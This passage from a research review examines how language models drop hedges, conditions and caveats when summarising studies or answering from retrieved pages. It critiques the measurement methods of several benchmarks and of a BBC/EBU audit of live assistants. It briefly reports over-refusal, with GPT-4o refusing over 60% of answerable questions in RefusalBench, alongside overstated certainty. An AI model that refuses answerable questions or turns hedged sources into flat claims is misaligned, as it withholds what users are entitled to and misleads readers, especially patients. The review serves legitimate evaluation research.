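| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handover | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b, handover | 53 | 44 | 38 |

Multiplying the columns shows that only 11–24% of the original pairs reached the reader at the right level of certainty, while 15–23% became definite statements. About half or more were left out, which is partly the purpose of a summary. Among retained targets, only 4–6% moved part of the way towards certainty and 1–2% became more hedged. All these outcomes together leave 8–16% of retained targets unaccounted for, which Du and colleagues do not explain.

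The last column includes negations as well as hedges, so it doesn't give the share of hedges that became facts. Of the 9,184 pairs, 3,233 (35%) are negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which express no doubt. Models probably rarely delete "no evidence of", which would reverse the finding. If a negation was scored as "made definite", the model more likely reworded it. Du and colleagues' full list has only nine negation cues, and "not" isn't among them. They explain how they searched for targets in the output but not how they determined the certainty level there. If they looked for the listed cues, "You do not have pneumonia" would have counted as a definite claim that the patient has it.

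Du and colleagues do not break these results down by level, but assuming that negations also make up 35% of the retained pairs gives rough limits. If every negation counted as "made definite", models turned only 4–15% of the remaining pairs into flat statements. If none did, the figure is 58–69%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between.

Reworded hedges raise a similar problem. In a version for patients, "possible pneumonia" naturally becomes "You may have pneumonia". The full cue list includes "may be", "may represent" and "may reflect", but not "may have", so a search limited to the list would count this hedge as lost. The patient versions, which need the most rewording, kept the original level of certainty less often than the handover summaries did. The difference could come from real losses, missed rewordings or both.

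The source labels also contain errors. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct on average. The rest had a wrong cue or a wrong target. If the software attached "possible" to the wrong one of two diseases, a summary that described both correctly could lose points, so even a perfect model would probably have scored well below 100%.

Du and colleagues' results are good evidence that models often drop clinical hedges, but weak evidence of the exact rate. The share of hedges preserved rose when they told the models not to make uncertain statements definite, which suggests that their measure detects real losses. But the same instruction asked the models to stay close to the source, and closer wording would raise the score even if the models had kept the hedges all along and the cue matching had missed the reworded ones.

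In a newer radiology study, *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results for at least one model. They altered the conclusions of 300 CT and MRI reports, either by swapping words or by deleting content, and had six models summarise the original and altered versions for patients. The swaps came from a list of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. A separate model, GPT-5, judged whether each summary preserved the certainty of the diagnoses, answering yes or no.

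GPT-5-mini did best, with a "yes" for about 85% of its summaries after word swaps and about 90% after deletions. However, when the swapped word was a marker of certainty, such as "possible" or "definite", 22.3% of its summaries did not reflect the change. Some of these misses may be scoring errors, because a change counted as reflected only if GPT-5 listed it in wording that the software could match. Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen3 (4B), the two smallest models, did much worse. After word swaps, fewer than half of their summaries kept the condition, location, severity and certainty of the findings intact.

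Two radiologists rated 105 of the cases. Their agreement with each other was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5 agreed with them about equally well (0.55–0.56). The 85–90% figure therefore depends on a judgment that trained readers often disagree on.

### Claims that become broader

A summary can overstate a study without dropping a hedge. Suppose a report states that "Velorin cut relapses among the 40 adults in the trial", and a summary says "Velorin cuts relapses". Neither sentence is hedged, but the summary applies to everyone and has no time limit. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this kind of broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

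They looked for three changes:

- A result about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category, with no "some" or "75%" to limit it.
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation, as when a therapy that helped patients becomes one that doctors should use.

One study found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which leaves out the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period.

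Broadening a claim overlaps with losing its hedges, because both make a study sound more conclusive than it was. But Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often still contained words like "suggests" and "may". One original text stated that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. The summary is more hedged than the source but also broader. Under the specification set out earlier, an answer like this would need separate marks for certainty and population.

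In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Given a plain request for a summary, DeepSeek produced 46 summaries with a broad conclusion, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 and LLaMA 3.3 produced 89. Across the three prompts tested, the increase over the abstracts ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points for these models. For Claude models it ranged from −1 to 20 points, and they did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Almost all the errors made conclusions broader. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed three.

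Newer models were often, but not always, worse. On the medical abstracts, the increase was 31 points for LLaMA 2, less than half that for LLaMA 3.3. It was 30 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 45 for ChatGPT-4o and 21 for the later ChatGPT-4.5. All of these models are now old, so little can be concluded about current ones, but the results show that progress in other abilities did not reliably bring progress in this one.

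Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the 100 full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of the experts' summaries of containing a broad conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would, which is a little over twice as many, not 4.85 times. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that summaries by press officers would probably have been a less demanding comparison.

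Peters and Chin-Yee's labels are more dependable than most in this field. Agreement between coders ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probably because tense and missing quantifiers are easier to spot than degrees of confidence. The rules also catch some harmless changes, since a well-supported result can reasonably be stated in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader claims appeared in the original texts and did not assess whether the evidence justified them.

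### Why the rates differ so much

In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) had ChatGPT-4 rewrite 275 abstracts of cancer treatment reviews in three ways, including one meant to sound more emotional. They classified the conclusion of each abstract and rewrite as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, and by whether it favoured the treatment. Neither classification changed in the rewrites. The table shows this result alongside the others.

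| Study | What the researchers scored | What counted as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues, sentences | One sentence | Any difference in certainty | 12.5–75.3% |
| Belem and colleagues, documents | One matched claim or sentence | Any difference in certainty | 2.0–24.8% |
| Du and colleagues | One retained target | Cue gone, claim now definite | 38–45% |
| Paschali and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | One summary | Certainty not preserved | 10–15% |
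| Peters and Chin-Yee, medical abstracts | One summary | Broader conclusion (net increase) | −1 to 73 points |
| Šuto Pavičić and colleagues | One summary | Different overall category | 0% |

Asking for a news story instead of a paraphrase raised the rate of certainty changes by about 15 to 27 points for Claude, Gemini and Qwen, but by only 5 to 7 for gpt-5.4-nano and Llama. Writing for patients had no consistent effect. Du and colleagues found it worse than writing for clinicians, while Belem and colleagues found it usually better than paraphrasing. How freely a model can rewrite may matter more than the audience. Du and colleagues' models could reorganise documents averaging 572 words, whereas Belem and colleagues' models were told to simplify one short sentence and keep every clinical detail.

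A label for a whole summary can hide changes to individual claims. If a review concludes that a treatment may help but the evidence is weak, a rewrite could change "may help" to "helps" in several places and still get the same label by ending with "more research is needed". Šuto Pavičić and colleagues' finding of no change is reassuring about the overall verdict, but it is weak evidence about individual sentences. Their software also found more words associated with confidence and authority in ChatGPT's versions than in the plain-language summaries written by the reviews' authors.

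Paschali and colleagues gave each summary a single yes-or-no score, with no partial credit for correct findings, which should produce more failures than scoring each finding separately. Even so, GPT-5-mini did far better than the models Du and colleagues tested. The choice of models accounts for some of that gap. The scoring method may account for much of the rest, because one study used a model to compare meaning and the other used software to match phrases.

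In Belem and colleagues' tests, the models distorted scientific text much more than radiology text, even though the radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging words (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54). One explanation the researchers suggest is that models have seen similar scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar wording. But the tests also differed in text length and instructions. The scientific findings averaged 29 words, while the radiology sentences averaged about 11. The models were also told to avoid copying phrases from the source when paraphrasing the scientific findings, which forced them to reword hedges. They were not told this for the radiology sentences.

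That instruction can't be the whole explanation. In the document tests, it was in the paraphrasing prompt for radiology but not the one for abstracts, and the models still distorted the abstracts more. The two fields probably do differ, but that doesn't make clinical text safe from distortion. Du and colleagues' documents were all clinical, and a third were sections of radiology reports.

The same answer can pass one test and fail another. If a model rewrites "Velorin could cut relapses by a third" as "Velorin may reduce relapses by a third", Belem and colleagues' scoring model would probably detect no clear difference. A search for the phrases on Du and colleagues' full list would find no hedge, because "may reduce" isn't on it. If the model instead writes "Velorin cuts relapses by a third", Belem and colleagues' method would almost certainly flag it as inflation, but Peters and Chin-Yee's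 coders might well pass it, because the original was already a general statement about the drug.

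## What happens when models answer questions from retrieved pages

A model that rewrites a page has to cover most of it, but a model that answers a question needs only the words that fit the question. Asked "How much does Velorin cut relapses?", it can answer "by a third" and leave out the page's "could" or "if". It may also have learned an answer in training. Researchers have studied both effects with short passages written for the purpose, mostly on models that are now old. Journalists and medical researchers have separately checked the answers of commercial assistants, but none of them set out to count lost hedges.

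### Passages about invented people

In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) tested what models do when a passage only seems to answer a question. They gave each model one sentence and one question, and the model had to copy the shortest possible answer from the sentence or reply "None" if the sentence didn't answer the question. In one case, the sentence stated that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and the question was what they fought for.

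The experiment depends on the Zogloxians being fictional, because a model has no stored facts about them and can only go by the passage. If the sentence had been about the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, a model could have answered "women's rights" without reading it. It would have been using parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Earlier researchers tried to rule out parametric knowledge by contradicting it, for example with a passage in which Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. But if a model then gets the answer wrong, it is hard to tell whether it misread the passage or read it correctly and still answered from parametric knowledge.

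Basmov and colleagues started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could already answer and swapped the real names for invented ones. Each question had a sentence that answered it, and they rewrote that sentence in five ways so that it no longer did. The examples here are slightly shortened.

| Form | Sentence | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Women's rights |
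| Negated | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None |
| Doubtful | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None |
| Modal | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None |
| Conditional, "if" part | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, society might have changed. | None |
| Conditional, "would" part | In a progressive society, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None |

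The models tested were two versions of GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. All did almost perfectly on the plain sentences, and all but Mixtral did well on those with "did not". Most did noticeably worse on those with "unlikely". Every model's score dropped sharply on the modal and conditional sentences, especially those with modal verbs such as "might".

Basmov and colleagues found that in 94.64% of ChatGPT's errors on the five altered forms, it answered as if the sentence were plain. Told what the Zogloxians would have fought for in a progressive society, ChatGPT replied that they fought for women's rights. The figure is a share of ChatGPT's errors, not of all the qualifiers it met. When ChatGPT went wrong, it hardly ever invented anything. It took the right words from the passage and dropped the ones that made them hypothetical, as the assistant did with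 the Velorin page.

With only fifty sentences per form, a model that got half of them right could have a true score from about 36% to 64%. But the drop appeared in every model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The answer format is a more serious limitation. Models had to copy a phrase or write "None", so they couldn't reply "possibly women's rights", which would be a good answer under the specification set out earlier and more useful than "None". The experiment therefore shows whether a model noticed that a sentence was hypothetical, but not whether it would have kept the "might" if allowed to. The wording of the questions also made the error more likely. "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" presupposes that they fought for something, just as "how much" presupposes that Velorin works. Basmov and colleagues deliberately kept this wording, since "What might the Zogloxians have fought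 for?" would have had an answer in the text. This makes the test harder but not unrealistic, because real users do ask questions with false presuppositions.

### Right for the wrong reason

Basmov and colleagues then tested the same six forms with sentences about real things, such as bigos, a Polish stew. Some sentences matched what the models knew and others contradicted it. The correct reply to "What is Bigos?" was "None" for all three of the following sentences, but whether the models gave it depended on what they already knew.

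| Sentence | What the model knows | How often it correctly replied "None" |
|---|---|---|
| Bigos could have been a stew. | Bigos is a stew | Least often |
| Zorg could have been a stew. | Nothing about Zorg | In between |
| Bigos could have been a cake. | Bigos is a stew | Most often (except LLaMA 2) |

The models that scored high on sentences like the one about cake also tended to reply "None" when a plain sentence contradicted what they had learned in training, and there "None" was wrong. Basmov and colleagues concluded that models decline to answer when a text conflicts with their stored knowledge, whatever the grammar of the sentence. Declining happened to be correct on the hypothetical sentences, so the models were often "right for the wrong reasons". LLaMA 2 instead tended to respond to such conflicts with the answer it had learned in training, so its score didn't rise.

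Sometimes a model gave its stored answer instead of using the passage. Given a sentence saying that the Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now, one model answered "Euro", which is true but not supported by the sentence. Such answers made up 22% of the errors on the contradicting sentences.

Basmov and colleagues hypothesize that a model compares a possible answer in the text with what it learned in training, gives the answer if the two match, and tends to withhold it if they differ. If they are right, a search-augmented model is most likely to drop a hedge when the hedged claim matches what it learned in training. A model trained on dozens of press releases stating that Velorin cuts relapses would be more likely to drop the hedge from a page saying that it may do so than a model that had never encountered the drug. A developer who tested only with well-known falsehoods ("the moon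 may be made of cheese") would underestimate the fault, so an audit should use invented subjects.

GPT-4 answered correctly on plain sentences even when the sentences contradicted its stored knowledge, at least with one of the two prompts tested. But on hypothetical sentences, its stored knowledge influenced its answers. Better instructions raised the scores but didn't remove the gap between plain and hypothetical sentences.

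All these models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are only of historical interest. The method remains more useful than the results. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat on models from 2025 or 2026, but newer tests examine related problems.

### Claims that hold only under a condition

The most recent study, *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026), concerns claims that are true only for a certain group, setting, dose or time. One of its examples is a finding that having two or more births lowered the risk of breast cancer only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. A model that reports this finding without mentioning the mutation implies that the lower risk applies to women in general, which the researchers didn't find.

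Anuyah and colleagues collected 1,397 such claims from papers on the genetics of prostate cancer and 1,586 from posts on the discussion site Reddit, and generated several thousand more from templates. They made five versions of each claim and asked models whether the source text supported it. If a page says "Velorin cuts relapses in adults with mild disease", the versions would look like this:

| Version | Claim to check | Correct label |
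|---|---|---|
| Original | Velorin cuts relapses in adults with mild disease. | Supported |
| Condition removed | Velorin cuts relapses. | Not enough evidence |
| Condition replaced | Velorin cuts relapses in children. | Not enough evidence |
| Condition contradicted | Velorin cuts relapses except in adults with mild disease. | Not supported |
| Claim contradicted | Velorin increases relapses in adults with mild disease. | Not supported |

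Their overgeneralization rate is the share of the three versions with an altered condition that a model wrongly labelled "supported". For four language models given instructions and at most a few examples, the rate was 22–36% on the medical papers and 10–20% on Reddit. The models labelled all five versions correctly for no more than a fifth of the claims in either collection. Qwen2.5 (32B) would have looked reliable if tested only on the original medical claims, because it was right about 92% of them, but it was right about only 47% of those with the condition removed.

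The correct label for a claim with its condition removed is debatable. Some careful readers would say that a page about adults with mild disease partly supports "Velorin cuts relapses", but the models could not choose "partly supported" as a label. Models can still learn the task. PubMedBERT, a small model that Anuyah and colleagues trained on part of the data, labelled all five versions correctly for 91% of the medical claims.

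In a second experiment, models had to find the claims in the text themselves and write down each one with its condition, which is closer to what an assistant does. When GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent model, correctly identified a claim in a medical paper, it also gave the right condition 73% of the time. The other four models ranged from 63% to 81%. On average, the five models lost or garbled about 30% of the conditions on claims they had identified correctly. The models had explicit instructions to include the conditions, which an ordinary user asking about Velorin would not give.

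Two tests from 2025 support the same conclusion, though neither used a search system's normal output. In *CoRE* (2025), models read a story and judged whether a described outcome was true, false or unsure. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.67–0.82 for "true" and "false". For "unsure", GPT-4o scored 0.46 and five other models scored between 0 and 0.24. The human labels were reasonably consistent (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the stories weren't impossible to judge.

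*CondAmbigQA* (2025) used questions whose answers depend on conditions that the user hasn't stated. The models scored only 0.305–0.317 for spelling out those conditions, but this probably makes them look worse than they are, because the scoring is strict. When Qwen2.5 was asked for the capital of France, it correctly gave "Paris as the current capital" as the condition and still got only 0.62. The same answer then listed former French capitals without saying when they had held that status, so a model can evidently state a condition and fail to apply it a sentence later.

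### When the evidence is weak or mixed

Retrieved pages can also be a poor basis for an unhedged answer, because they may contradict each other, leave out what the user needs, or come from unreliable sites. Several research groups have tested whether models become more careful in such cases.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer from a supplied passage and introduced a defect, such as adding a second, conflicting revenue figure or deleting the name the question asked for. The models had to refuse and give the right reason. With a single document, the best of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4, did this 73.0% of the time. With several documents, it scored 36.1% and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning did better.

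Refusing more often doesn't solve the problem by itself. With one document, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. None of the six kinds of defect is a hedged or conditional answer. The closest is a request for an opinion or prediction when the passage contains only facts, which is nearly the reverse.

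Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000* examines how models word their answers rather than whether they refuse. It has 500 questions, each with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous one, and checks whether a model hedges more with the ambiguous set. The researchers tested seven models and found that how firmly the models wrote did not match how good their sources were. They call these results "initial indications".

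The sources in *BLUFF-1000* differ in quality, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of changing "cuts" to "could cut" in one source. One of its measures, hedge precision, counts a hedge as appropriate if the model's answer was incorrect, regardless of how certain the source was. If the reference answer to the Velorin question is "a third" and a model writes "possibly a third" because its page said "could", the hedge counts as a mistake. This is a sensible way to measure calibration, but it would penalise a model for accurately reporting its source's hedge.

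Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, left wording aside completely and measured how many answers a model couldn't rule out. They turned questions from eight datasets, including news, health and programming, into multiple choice, and applied a statistical method called conformal prediction. It works in four steps:

1. The model assigns a probability p to each option.
2. On practice questions with known answers, the researchers calculate 1 − p for the correct option. A high value means that the model thought the correct answer unlikely.
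3. They choose a threshold that a set share of these values, such as 90%, do not exceed.
4. For a new question, they keep every option whose 1 − p is at or below the threshold.

The remaining options will include the correct one at least 90% of the time if the new questions resemble the practice ones. If the threshold is 0.7, an option needs a probability of at least 0.3 to remain. A model that gives "a third" 0.55, "a quarter" 0.35 and "a half" 0.10 would leave two options, and a more confident model would leave one. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the result with that of a second scoring rule.

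They found that search methods that improved accuracy usually also left fewer options. This did not hold when the search returned irrelevant documents, and retrieving more documents could increase confident errors. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example, not a measured result, in which a model is asked about drinking coffee in pregnancy. One document says it is safe, another says that too much can be risky, and the model follows the first. A model could plausibly favor the firmer page in this way.

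*URAG* rewards a small set of options as long as it contains the correct one. A model that gave "a third" a probability of 99% would do well even if every page it retrieved hedged that figure with "could", and the multiple-choice format gives it no way to report the hedge. Of the tests described so far, only the one with the Zogloxians changed the certainty of the source and kept everything else the same.

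| Test | What the researchers changed | What they scored | Changed the source's certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basmov and colleagues | One sentence's grammar | Whether the model declined to answer | Yes |
| Anuyah and colleagues | The claim to check | Whether the model called it supported | No |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Defects in the passage or question | Refusal for the right reason | Not separately |
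| *BLUFF-1000* | Quality of the sources | Hedging and correctness of the answer | Not separately |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Search method and documents | Accuracy and number of options left | No |

### News questions put to live assistants

The largest study of commercial assistants is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All of them asked the same 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and could add their own. They asked more than 3,000 questions in total. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion ("editorialization") and context.

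Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. These problems include missing links and outdated facts, such as naming a former pope as the current one, so the 45% does not measure how often assistants lose hedges. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and many of them came from Gemini. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, often because it named a broadcaster without linking to it. On average, the other three assistants had a significant problem of any kind in about 34% of their answers.

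The category closest to hedge loss is the separation of opinion from fact, where 6% of answers had a significant problem. At least 39 of the 45 percentage points therefore come from answers with no significant problem in this category. The 6% could be higher or lower than the rate of hedge loss, because the category includes opinions credited to the wrong person, even if the answer keeps every hedge, and journalists could record a lost probability under accuracy or context instead. The rate varied from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, but each rated only about 120 answers, and the BBC and EBU acknowledge that raters may have applied the scale differently.

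**Improvement at the BBC.** The BBC could compare its results with those of a smaller study it had run on answers from December 2024. The share of answers with significant problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. This fall is too large to put down to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Its cause is less certain, because the questions and some definitions changed, and the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. The BBC's 3% is also half the rate across all the broadcasters, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of assistants in general. Still, the fall is the best available sign that live products had become better at this by mid-2025. Accuracy improved less, with significant problems falling from 31% to 25% of answers.

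Many of the journalists complained about over-confidence, though they didn't score it. One BBC reviewer wrote that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know". When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

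The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The BBC and EBU cite a similar trend found by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In its tests, chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Fewer refusals mean that more answers now rely on pages that don't settle the question, and these pages contain the most hedges that an assistant could leave out. An assistant can still include words like "possibly" even if it answers every question.

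### Documented cases

The BBC and EBU's examples are more informative about hedges than their percentages are. Reviewers chose the examples because they were striking, so they are not evidence of how common each fault is.

After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey published a forecast of the death toll. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE noted that an accurate report would have given a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini wrote that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000", leaving out the probability. Perplexity's answer to an Italian broadcaster described the figures as not officially confirmed, but omitted that they were a forecast made just after the earthquake and not a count. Both answers contained a hedge, so a grader who looked only for hedges would have passed them.

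In explaining how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's account as fact, although several economists had disputed it. Perplexity included a line from a French satirical column in an otherwise factual answer. The line was about the hostility a guest might meet after driving a Tesla to a left-wing family dinner. In another answer, Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin, although according to the Canadian broadcaster CBC there are only rumours and speculation about his family. Perplexity cited no source for the names, so it may have taken them from a page that called them rumours and left out that qualification, or the model may have absorbed the rumour in training.

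Gemini's answer on whether Elon Musk made a Nazi salute relied on a longer chain of sources. It stated that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists, and cited a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and linked to a paywalled article in Le Monde. A reader would have had to go back two steps to learn whose opinion this was. The muscle researchers Greenberg studied lost their hedges over a similar series of citations, but that took years.

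Assistants also made claims weaker than their sources. ChatGPT's answer to a Belgian broadcaster was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events, had enough information to investigate 29, and found an effect in 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT understated the finding by dropping the condition "of those investigated". In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT each described a second Trump term as a possibility, months after it had begun. The White House page that Gemini cited was correct on this point.

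The assistants in this study have since moved to newer models, and these cases should be read as a record of mid-2025.

### Accurate sentences that mislead

In all of these cases, a careful reader could find the fault by comparing a sentence in the answer with its source. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that an answer can match its sources line by line and still leave a patient with a false belief, because people infer more from an answer than it literally says. A patient who asks a doctor for the symptoms of a disease and gets a list will assume that the disease exists. A doctor who knew that most specialists doubted the disease existed would say so, even though the patient hadn't asked.

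To test whether search assistants do the same, Wong and colleagues entered 178 medical queries into Perplexity and Google, whose AI Overviews appear above its search results. Some queries concerned 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. The researchers searched for each diagnosis by name, then for its symptoms. Other queries asked about 28 medical procedures, such as breast biopsies. GPT-4o checked the answers for particular omissions, and the researchers spot-checked its work.

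| Query | What they looked for | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a disputed diagnosis | That it is disputed | 100% | 100% |
| Symptoms of a disputed diagnosis | That it is disputed | 56% | 69% |
| Complications of a procedure | How common they are | 4% | 5% |
| Complications of a procedure | Benefits of the procedure | 6% | 10% |

When the query was just the name of a disputed diagnosis, both systems always mentioned the dispute, so they could evidently find out about it. They often left it out when the query took the disease for granted, even if their sources discussed the controversy. Only 26 queries asked about symptoms, so the exact percentages are rough, but a fall from 100% is hard to dismiss. As with the Zogloxian questions, the query presupposed something that the text called into doubt, and the model accepted the presupposition.

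The wording of a query also influenced which pages the systems used. Wong and colleagues asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the pages cited in the two answers using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared pages divided by the total number of distinct pages. It averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, where 1 would mean identical sources. When both answers cited the same page, they drew on different parts of it. So a user who asks why Velorin is effective may never see the page that says it might not be, and even a perfect check of the answer against the retrieved pages would not detect the omission.

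Some answers left out conditions that were in their sources. One, on whether to have a double mastectomy, reported that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons such as wanting to avoid cancer coming back. It omitted the source's statement that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations. The answer was accurate about patients' reasons, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the operation is better at preventing cancer.

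Other answers turned an association into a cause. Google's answer to whether antibiotics cause colon cancer began with "yes" and said they can slightly raise the risk. The underlying studies found that people who take antibiotics get the disease more often, which doesn't show that the drugs cause it. Another answer called a rise from 10.3% to 11.6% a "significant increase". In the source, "significant" meant statistically significant, or unlikely to be due to chance, but most patients would take it to mean "large".

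Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a system should answer only the question asked, and that unrequested warnings clutter the answer and patronise users. Someone who searches for the complications of an operation, for example, may already know its benefits. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that researchers and clinicians, who might want bare facts, have specialised tools. The objection has some force when an answer leaves out benefits, but much less when it leaves out that a diagnosis is disputed. That doubt was on the page and concerned what the user asked about, so the system can mention it without guessing what the patient has in mind. Likewise, an answer about Velorin's dosage should mention any doubt on the page about whether Velorin works.

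An answer that lists the symptoms of a disputed disease may have dropped no hedges, because the page probably stated each symptom without one. Labellers therefore have to apply the doubt about whether the disease exists to every claim that assumes it does, just as they would apply a "Hypotheses" heading to every claim under it.

### How readers respond

Lost hedges matter more when readers trust the answers, and many do. The BBC and EBU cite a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. They also cite a survey in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what is true.

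Sohn (2025) summarises earlier studies which found that displaying a citation can raise trust even if the source is irrelevant. Readers who check a citation and find that it doesn't support the answer report much lower trust. About a quarter of ChatGPT's citations didn't support its answers. A lost hedge is harder to catch than an irrelevant source because the linked page does contain the figure, as with the Velorin answer.

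There is less evidence on how confident wording affects readers. The Georgian broadcaster in the BBC and EBU study argued that polished, article-like answers create an illusion of reliability and that users may not question them. The worry is reasonable, because its reviewers had read many such answers, but they were assessing the assistants and did not test readers. Measuring the effect would take an experiment in which one group reads "Velorin could cut relapses by a third if an early signal holds", another reads "Velorin cuts relapses by a third", and both then say how likely they think the drug is to work. Neither the BBC and EBU nor Wong and colleagues ran such an experiment.

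The same goes for claims broadened beyond the people studied, such as "Velorin cuts relapses". A reader with the disease has good reason to apply that sentence to their own case, but counting how often models write such sentences doesn't measure how many readers do this or whether a "may" would stop them. Wong and colleagues cite research showing that people often read a statement about correlation as one about cause. If so, an assistant could copy "linked to a lower risk" from a page word for word and some readers would still conclude that the treatment works.

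Readers also blame the source for an assistant's errors. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. The Velorin page included both a "could" and an "if", but its writer might still lose readers because the assistant turned the claim into a promise.

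## What faithfulness and citation benchmarks detect

An automatic faithfulness check compares the answer with the documents the model worked from, and an automatic citation check tests whether the cited page supports the claim. Either one can catch the Velorin error only if it rejects "Velorin cuts relapses by a third" when the source says "Velorin could cut relapses by a third". Most definitions of support imply that a check should reject it, but few mention certainty, and the usual scores don't show how often a check misses this error.

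### Word overlap and embeddings

The simplest checks, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words that two texts share. All six words of "Velorin cuts relapses by a third" appear in the original Velorin sentence, if "cut" and "cuts" count as the same word, so the flat answer gets a perfect score for using only words from its source. Its coverage score is 50%, because it contains six of the source's twelve words. Dropping "could" and the "if" clause lowered that score, but dropping any other six words would have lowered it just as much.

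BERTScore compares the meanings of words rather than their spellings. It uses a language model to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Du and colleagues described the BERTScore of their clinical summaries and rewrites as around 82% in all conditions, but their full results range from 82.0% to 86.5%. The share of retained findings that kept their level of certainty varied much more, from 33.6% to 62.5%. A developer comparing two systems with scores of 82% and 86% would be unlikely to guess that one preserved certainty almost twice as often as the other. Telling the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the share of findings that kept their certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, but raised BERTScore by only 1.7 to 2.5 points.

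Across the twelve combinations of model, task and prompt, BERTScore rose and fell with the share of certainty preserved, and the figures give a correlation of 0.93. But both measures are higher when the wording stays close to the source's, which the improved prompt also asked for. Du and colleagues did not test removing only the hedges, so their results can't show whether BERTScore reacts to the hedges themselves.

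Comparing embeddings of whole sentences can also mislead. In the examples from Truong and colleagues described earlier, a denial of global warming was scored as more similar to "Global warming is real" than an emphatic agreement was.

### The "according to" test

Automatic checks usually imitate the judgments of human annotators. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed an influential standard for those judgments, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Annotators first decide whether they can understand the answer without seeing the source. They then read the source and decide whether it would be accurate to write "according to the document" in front of the answer. The verdict is yes or no, and an answer with only partial support counts as "not fully attributable".

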